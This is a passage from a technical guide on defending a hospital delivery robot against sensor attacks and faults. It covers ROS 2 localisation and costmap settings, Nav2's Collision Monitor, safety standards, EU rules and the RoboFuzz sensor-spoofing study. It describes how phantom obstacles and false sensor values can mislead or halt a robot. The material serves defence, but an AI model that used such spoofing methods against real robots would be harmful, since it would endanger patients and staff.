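|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Laser glare | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Projected light | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Laser stripes | 24.4% | 68.2% |
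| Purple bands | 42.6% | 61.6% |
| Cut image | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Blur | 0.1% | 44.4% |

Retraining helped a great deal with stripes and blur, but lowered performance in normal conditions by about 3 percentage points. It made little difference with projected light, and the model still failed most tasks when the image was cut. The retraining included all six kinds of interference in the test, so the results do not show how well the model would perform under a new kind. The researchers did not test the retrained models on the real arm.

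Retraining cannot restore detail lost in a saturated image, so a mobile robot should also check for images that are almost entirely white or that suddenly stop matching the previous ones, and slow down or stop when it finds them. The retraining did not cover the microphone attacks. For those, the robot could show the command it heard on a screen and wait for someone to confirm it before setting off.

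## Defences built into navigation software and safety systems

The ROS 2 programs on the hospital robot contain several checks that limit the damage from a bad reading. A builder can add filters such as GlassGuard, MirrorGuard or ISD-SLAM to reduce the number of bad readings that reach these programs. Some of the most useful built-in checks are off by default. The table gives the default settings as of late 2026.

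| Program | Response to bad readings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| *robot_localization* | Reject readings far from the prediction | No limit set, so it accepts everything |
| AMCL | Allow for laser readings that match nothing on the map | On |
| AMCL | Try random positions when scans stop matching | Off |
| Nav2 obstacle layer | Free the cells that a laser ray crosses | Off, though the example configuration turns it on |
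| Nav2 Collision Monitor | Stop when sensor data is late | On, after 2 seconds |

### Outlier rejection in robot_localization

The *robot_localization* package uses a Kalman filter to merge sensor readings. On the hospital robot, it could combine the wheel encoders and the gyroscope into the dead-reckoning estimate that AMCL then corrects. Moore's package page, *robot_localization*, lists the package as maintained, with version 4.0.0 dated 2 November 2026, although *FusionCore demo*, a forum post promoting a rival program, describes it as deprecated.

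The package runs the innovation test only if the builder sets a threshold. According to ROS's *State Estimation Nodes*, the default is the largest number the software can store, so the package accepts every reading. The setting is a Mahalanobis distance, the square root of the NIS score, so the 99.9% threshold of 10.83 becomes 3.29. In the earlier corridor example, 3.29 gives the same 66 cm limit, but entering 10.83 by mistake raises it to about 2.2 m.

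If a sensor stops sending data, the filter keeps predicting without corrections. The filter does not stop the robot, so another program has to decide when the estimate is too uncertain to keep driving.

Rejecting outliers can also trap a filter in a wrong estimate. FusionCore beat *robot_localization* on most of the campus robot's recordings, but in *Analysis on FusionCore vs robot_localization*, Kharwar describes a recording with long periods of poor satellite positions. FusionCore kept rejecting those positions while its estimate drifted, and its error was 61.4 m.

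Kharwar then changed the program so that a run of rejections increases its uncertainty, which loosens the test until it accepts satellite positions again. This cut the error to 28.7 m, but *robot_localization*, which had accepted every position, still did better.

### Random readings and lost positions in AMCL

AMCL scores each candidate position by checking where the laser readings would fall on the floor map. If a reading falls at distance d from the nearest mapped obstacle, its score is

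score = z_hit·e^(−d²/2σ²) + z_rand/r_max

where r_max is the LiDAR's maximum range. Nav2's *AMCL* gives defaults of 0.5 for both weights and 20 cm for σ. The second term allows for readings that match nothing on the map, such as those from a visitor or a phantom. With a 20 m LiDAR, a reading that falls exactly on a mapped wall scores 0.525, and one that falls 1 m from any wall scores 0.025. AMCL cubes the scores and adds them up, so a reading that fits nothing contributes almost nothing. It cannot rule out a position that fits the rest of the scan.

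By default, AMCL uses 60 readings spread evenly around the scan. If an attacker replaces an 80° sector with a false wall, about 13 of those readings are false. The true position still fits the other 47, so it scores much higher than a position that fits only the false wall. A long corridor gives less protection because, as in the earlier scan-matching example, the side walls do not show how far along it the robot is. The 13 false readings could then outnumber three true ones from the door at the end.

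AMCL can also recover from a completely wrong position by adding random candidates across the map. When this feature is on, the program keeps a fast and a slow average of how well the scans fit, and replaces this share of the candidates:

1 − (fast average/slow average)

With the suggested rates of 0.1 and 0.001, the fast average falls by 5% and the slow one by 0.05% when the fit suddenly halves. AMCL then replaces about 5% of the candidates.

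Leaving the feature off keeps all the candidates near the last estimate, so false readings can drag the estimate gradually but can't make it jump to another ward. But if a porter pushes the robot to another ward, the robot can't find its position again without help. With the feature on, it may recover, but a burst of false readings also produces random candidates, and one of them may fit a similar corridor elsewhere in the building.

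AMCL normally updates only after the robot has moved 25 cm or turned about 11°. False laser readings therefore have little effect on a stationary robot's position estimate, which is a modest reason to stop the robot when the scans look wrong.

### How many misses remove a phantom

Many occupancy grids store each cell's probability p as log-odds:

l = ln(p/(1 − p))

A value of zero means even odds. Each laser reading that ends in the cell is a hit and adds to the value, and each ray that passes through is a miss and subtracts from it. Suppose a hit adds 0.85, a miss subtracts 0.41 and the value cannot rise above 3.5. These settings are close to the defaults of OctoMap, a widely used 3D mapping library.

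| Readings | Log-odds | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| One phantom hit | 0.85 | 70% |
| Four hits | 3.40 | 97% |
| Five hits | 3.50 (the ceiling) | 97% |
| Then eight misses | 0.22 | 55% |
| Then a ninth miss | −0.19 | 45% |

At ten scans a second, a phantom raises the cell's value to its ceiling in half a second, and the software then needs 0.9 seconds of misses to bring the cell below even odds of being occupied. Without the ceiling, a phantom that lasted ten seconds would raise the value to 85, and the software would need 208 misses, or about 21 seconds, to do the same.

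A hit counts about twice as much as a miss, so a cell tends to stay occupied if more than about a third of its readings are hits. A phantom obstacle that appears in half the scans therefore remains on the map, while a glass pane that the LiDAR detects in only a fifth of the scans disappears.

In Nav2's standard obstacle layer (*obstacle_layer.cpp*, by Marder-Eppstein, Lu and Macenski), one false reading is enough to create a phantom obstacle and one ray is enough to remove it, because the layer does not add up evidence from successive readings. At the default rate of five updates a second, a brief phantom can disappear after 0.2 seconds.

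With either method, a ray has to pass through the cell before the phantom disappears. There are several reasons why this may never happen:

- The robot has left. The phantom blocks a corridor, the planner chooses another route, and the LiDAR never scans that corridor again. The phantom stays on the building-wide costmap and affects later trips.
- The cell is too far away. By default, Nav2 marks obstacles up to 2.5 m from the sensor and frees cells up to 3 m away. A robot that keeps 4 m from the phantom will not remove it.
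- The pulse does not return. In a large lobby, there may be nothing within range behind the phantom. According to Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, the software does not treat a missing echo as open floor unless the builder changes a setting.
- The source of the phantom is still there. A fixed mirror can produce a new hit in every scan.

Changing the setting for missing echoes solves the lobby problem but creates a risk near glass and mirrors. A pane or mirror can also send the pulse away so that no echo returns, and the software would then mark the obstacle's cells as free.

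Even with clearing on, old obstacles sometimes remain. In the forum thread *Obstacle and voxel layer not raytracing free space properly*, a user reports that some of a cylinder's old positions stayed marked after it was moved around a simulator, although the clearing range was 10 m. This is a single report, but it is a good reason to test clearing on the actual robot.

### Using the layers against glass

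The obstacle layer can erase only its own marks. When Nav2 combines it with the stored map, the default setting keeps the higher of the two costs. If the stored map shows a glass wall, the LiDAR cannot remove it from the costmap, even though its pulses pass through the glass. Drawing glass walls on the stored map, as suggested earlier for mirrors, takes little effort and is probably the best defence for a building that rarely changes. An ultrasonic sensor with its own layer can provide similar protection against hitting panes that are missing from the map.

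The same rule also preserves phantom obstacles. If a depth camera marks one in its own layer, the LiDAR cannot clear it, however many rays pass through that space.

Nav2's *Costmap 2D* also lists a denoise layer, which filters out false obstacles caused by noise by removing small, isolated groups of occupied cells. This suits stray points from an ageing LiDAR but not a phantom wall, which is neither small nor isolated. The filter could also remove a real obstacle, such as the pole of a drip stand, which may fill only one 5 cm cell.

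### Recovery behaviours

When no route exists, the robot clears its costmap, tries again, spins and waits. Clearing helps if a phantom obstacle has gone and only its marks remain in the costmap. If the phantom is still in the scan, it returns with the next update. Clearing also erases any glass that the LiDAR detected at a right angle, so the new route may go through a pane.

Spinning in place gives the camera new views, but it does not change where a mirror's phantom obstacle appears. Moving a metre to one side would often be more informative. Waiting works when a person walks away or a fault is temporary, but it does not remove a phantom caused by a mirror.

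Nav2 arranges these actions in a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies of such trees in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* and found that the builder usually has to include the recovery for each problem in advance. They conclude that ordinary trees are not enough when a robot has to reason about uncertainty. The hospital robot faces such uncertainty when a corridor appears blocked, because the costmap marks a phantom obstacle and a parked bed in the same way. A builder could add a branch that compares the LiDAR with another sensor before clearing anything.

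### The Collision Monitor

Nav2's Collision Monitor checks speed commands shortly before they reach the motors. It normally bypasses the costmap and planner, and counts laser, depth or ultrasonic points inside zones around the robot. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes four kinds of zone:

- A stop zone halts the robot until the obstacle has gone.
- A slowdown zone multiplies the robot's speed by a set factor, 0.5 by default.
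- A limit zone caps the speed, at 0.5 m/s by default.
- An approach zone slows the robot to keep it a set time from a collision, two seconds by default.

If several zones apply, Nav2's collision monitor uses the strictest. For an approach zone, the code in *collision_monitor_node.cpp* multiplies the commanded speed by the time to collision divided by the set time. For example, if the set time is two seconds and the planner commands 1 m/s toward an obstacle 1 m ahead, the collision is one second away and the monitor halves the speed. According to Nav2, the monitor typically processes a 360-point laser scan in 4 to 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for this job.

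A zone normally needs four points to trigger, which filters out single stray readings. But a LiDAR taking one reading per degree puts only one or two points on a 3 cm pole 1 m away, so a drip stand could fail to trigger the zone. By default, the monitor also ignores depth-camera points more than 50 cm above the floor, including those on the top of an overbed table, which a tall robot may hit first.

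The data timeout stops the robot if a sensor has sent nothing for two seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 2 m. Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* tutorial sets the timeout to five seconds, which allows 5 m of travel at the same speed. An example in the main documentation sets it to 0.2 seconds for the LiDAR, which allows 20 cm and is far more suitable for a ward. Setting the value to zero turns the timeout off.

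The timeout measures the age of the data, not its accuracy, so the monitor accepts an old scan if a faulty driver keeps sending it with new timestamps. The monitor also stops the robot for any phantom obstacle with enough points, but not for a pane of glass that produces none.

### Certified scanners, bumpers and speed limits

Nav2's documentation compares the Collision Monitor with a certified safety scanner, but notes that it runs on an ordinary processor and does not provide certified real-time safety. A certified safety layer works separately from the navigation software. Its laser scanner monitors a protective zone and cuts power to the drive when something enters the zone, whatever the planner has commanded. The scanner also tests its own electronics and window, and stops the robot if it finds a fault. A bumper also stops the robot on contact.

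Speed determines how large the protective zone has to be. A robot with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a needs a stopping distance of

s = v·t + v²/(2a)

A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 70 cm to stop from 1 m/s, but about 10 cm from 0.3 m/s. A certified speed monitor can switch to a longer protective zone when the robot drives faster, and stop the robot if it exceeds the speed limit.

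ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, last revised in 2023, requires the system that detects people to reach performance level d. This corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous operation. The standard leaves the additional hazards of public areas to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. It therefore suits a truck carrying linen through a hospital's basement tunnel better than a robot moving among visitors on a ward.

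The failure rate covers breakdowns in the safety system itself, so it excludes errors made by a working scanner, such as measuring the wall behind a glass door or detecting a phantom object in a mirror. The rate also can't describe attacks, because an attacker can repeat a successful method whenever they like.

### Rules on deliberate corruption

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace a 2006 directive, requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of tampering with that software. As adopted, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

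The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to operate in an enclosed area, to have devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both. A supervisor must also be able to stop the machine remotely.

These rules clearly cover someone who breaks into the robot's computer. They don't mention mirrors, laser pulses or printed patches, so the manufacturer has to judge in its risk assessment whether such an attack is reasonably foreseeable. Published demonstrations make it harder to argue that these attacks are unforeseeable, though few of them used a slow indoor robot.

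### RoboFuzz and the record of past obstacles

An attacker who gets into a robot's computer can send the control program false readings without touching the sensor. In *How to Secure Autonomous Mobile Robots?* (2021), Wang, Tok and colleagues tested this on an iRobot Create 2, a programmable robot based on a vacuum cleaner. They added an ultrasonic distance sensor and a Raspberry Pi computer, then altered the sensor's values over Wi-Fi.

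The researchers' tool, RoboFuzz, sends false but plausible sensor values. When the robot approaches a wall, for example, the reported distance starts to rise, as it would if a pet were walking away. The researchers compared RoboFuzz with Radamsa, a general software-testing tool that produces erratic values, and with a harmful change made at a random moment. The two goals were to bring the robot within 5 cm of an obstacle, which counted as a crash, and to keep it out of a second room.

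| Method | Crash | Kept out of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Radamsa | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Change at a random moment | 5 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| RoboFuzz | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The paper's figure of "up to 93.3%" is the result for the second room. The crash attack worked every time. The control program rejected Radamsa's values because they fluctuated too much, so a simple plausibility filter stops crude errors but not well-timed false values.

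The Shade detector combines three checks. It measures the sensor's response time, which is normally 2 to 12 milliseconds but 200 to 250 when values travel over the network. It also compares readings with a record of obstacles from earlier trips and monitors network traffic. Shade detected all 20 attacks in the main test. It took an average of 0.6 seconds to detect false values, but 27 seconds when the attacker silenced a sensor that reports only nearby obstacles. That silence looks normal until the robot reaches a wall in its records.

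Detection was faster when the attack began near a wall, taking between 0.6 and 3 seconds at a distance of 25 cm. The robot moved at 5 cm/s, so it travelled at most 15 cm before detection. A delivery robot moving at 1 m/s would travel up to 3 m in the same time.

After an alarm, a second program slows the robot by 10% and steers it using the obstacle record. In a small test room, the robot's cleaning distance was 4.1% shorter than normal and the run took 5% longer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work in a new room or after someone moves the furniture. If an obstacle missing from the record blocks the robot, the robot plays a sound, waits a second and continues. That may be acceptable for a light vacuum cleaner moving no faster than a person with a walking frame, but a heavy hospital robot should not keep moving towards a patient it cannot detect.

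The response-time check works only because the false values came over the network; false readings caused by a mirror or a laser pulse have normal timing. The obstacle record applies more widely, as long as the hospital robot uses it for walls and doors and not for beds. The researchers got into the robot through default or weak login details, so a strong password would also have blocked that route.

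### The cost of stopping

For a wheeled robot on a level floor, stopping prevents most collisions that its own movement would cause. But it also gives an attacker an easy way to disable the robot, because a phantom obstacle in the stop zone can keep it stopped for as long as the phantom lasts.

False alarms have the same effect without an attacker. If the software runs ten checks a second and one in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the robot stops about every 17 minutes, or 29 times in an eight-hour shift. If each stop takes three minutes of a nurse's time, the total is almost an hour and a half. A robot that instead slows down for five seconds and continues would lose about two and a half minutes in total.

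| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A few seconds | The cause of the alarm remains unknown |
| Look again from another position | Several seconds | There may be no room to move, and some false objects look real from both positions |
| Take another route | A longer trip | An attacker can steer the robot by blocking corridors |
| Call a person | Minutes of staff time | Nobody may be free, and frequent calls teach staff to ignore them |
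| Stop and wait | A blocked corridor | The robot may never start again |

Slowing down is usually the best first response because it makes the other responses safer. At 0.3 m/s, the robot needs only about 10 cm to stop, so it has time to look again before choosing what to do. If the second view confirms an obstacle, the robot can take another route, and if the sensors still disagree, it can call staff. The call should include the camera image and the reason for the alarm, so staff can often resolve the problem without walking to the robot.

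A robot that stops in the wrong place can block a fire door, a lift or the path of an emergency bed, and stopping halfway across a road is dangerous. The robot should therefore continue slowly for the few metres to a safe waiting place if it still has a sensor reliable enough to guide it.

Drones have fewer options because they cannot simply switch off their motors. In their 2025 tutorial, *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover*, Dash and Pattabiraman contrast responses such as hovering or returning home with methods that let the vehicle complete its mission. One of their methods identifies the corrupted sensors, then estimates the vehicle's state from the healthy ones and data recorded before the attack. They have tested their tools on drones and ground rovers, but leave cameras and LiDARs, the sensors the hospital robot depends on most, to future work.

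Within the stopping distance, the robot should stop for anything its safety scanner detects. Builders should not weaken this certified stop zone for fear that someone will use it to halt the robot. Anyone can already halt an indoor robot by standing in front of it, and a stopped delivery is much less serious than an injured patient. The slower checks are for objects further away, where a mistake causes a delay and the robot can still brake if the obstacle is real.
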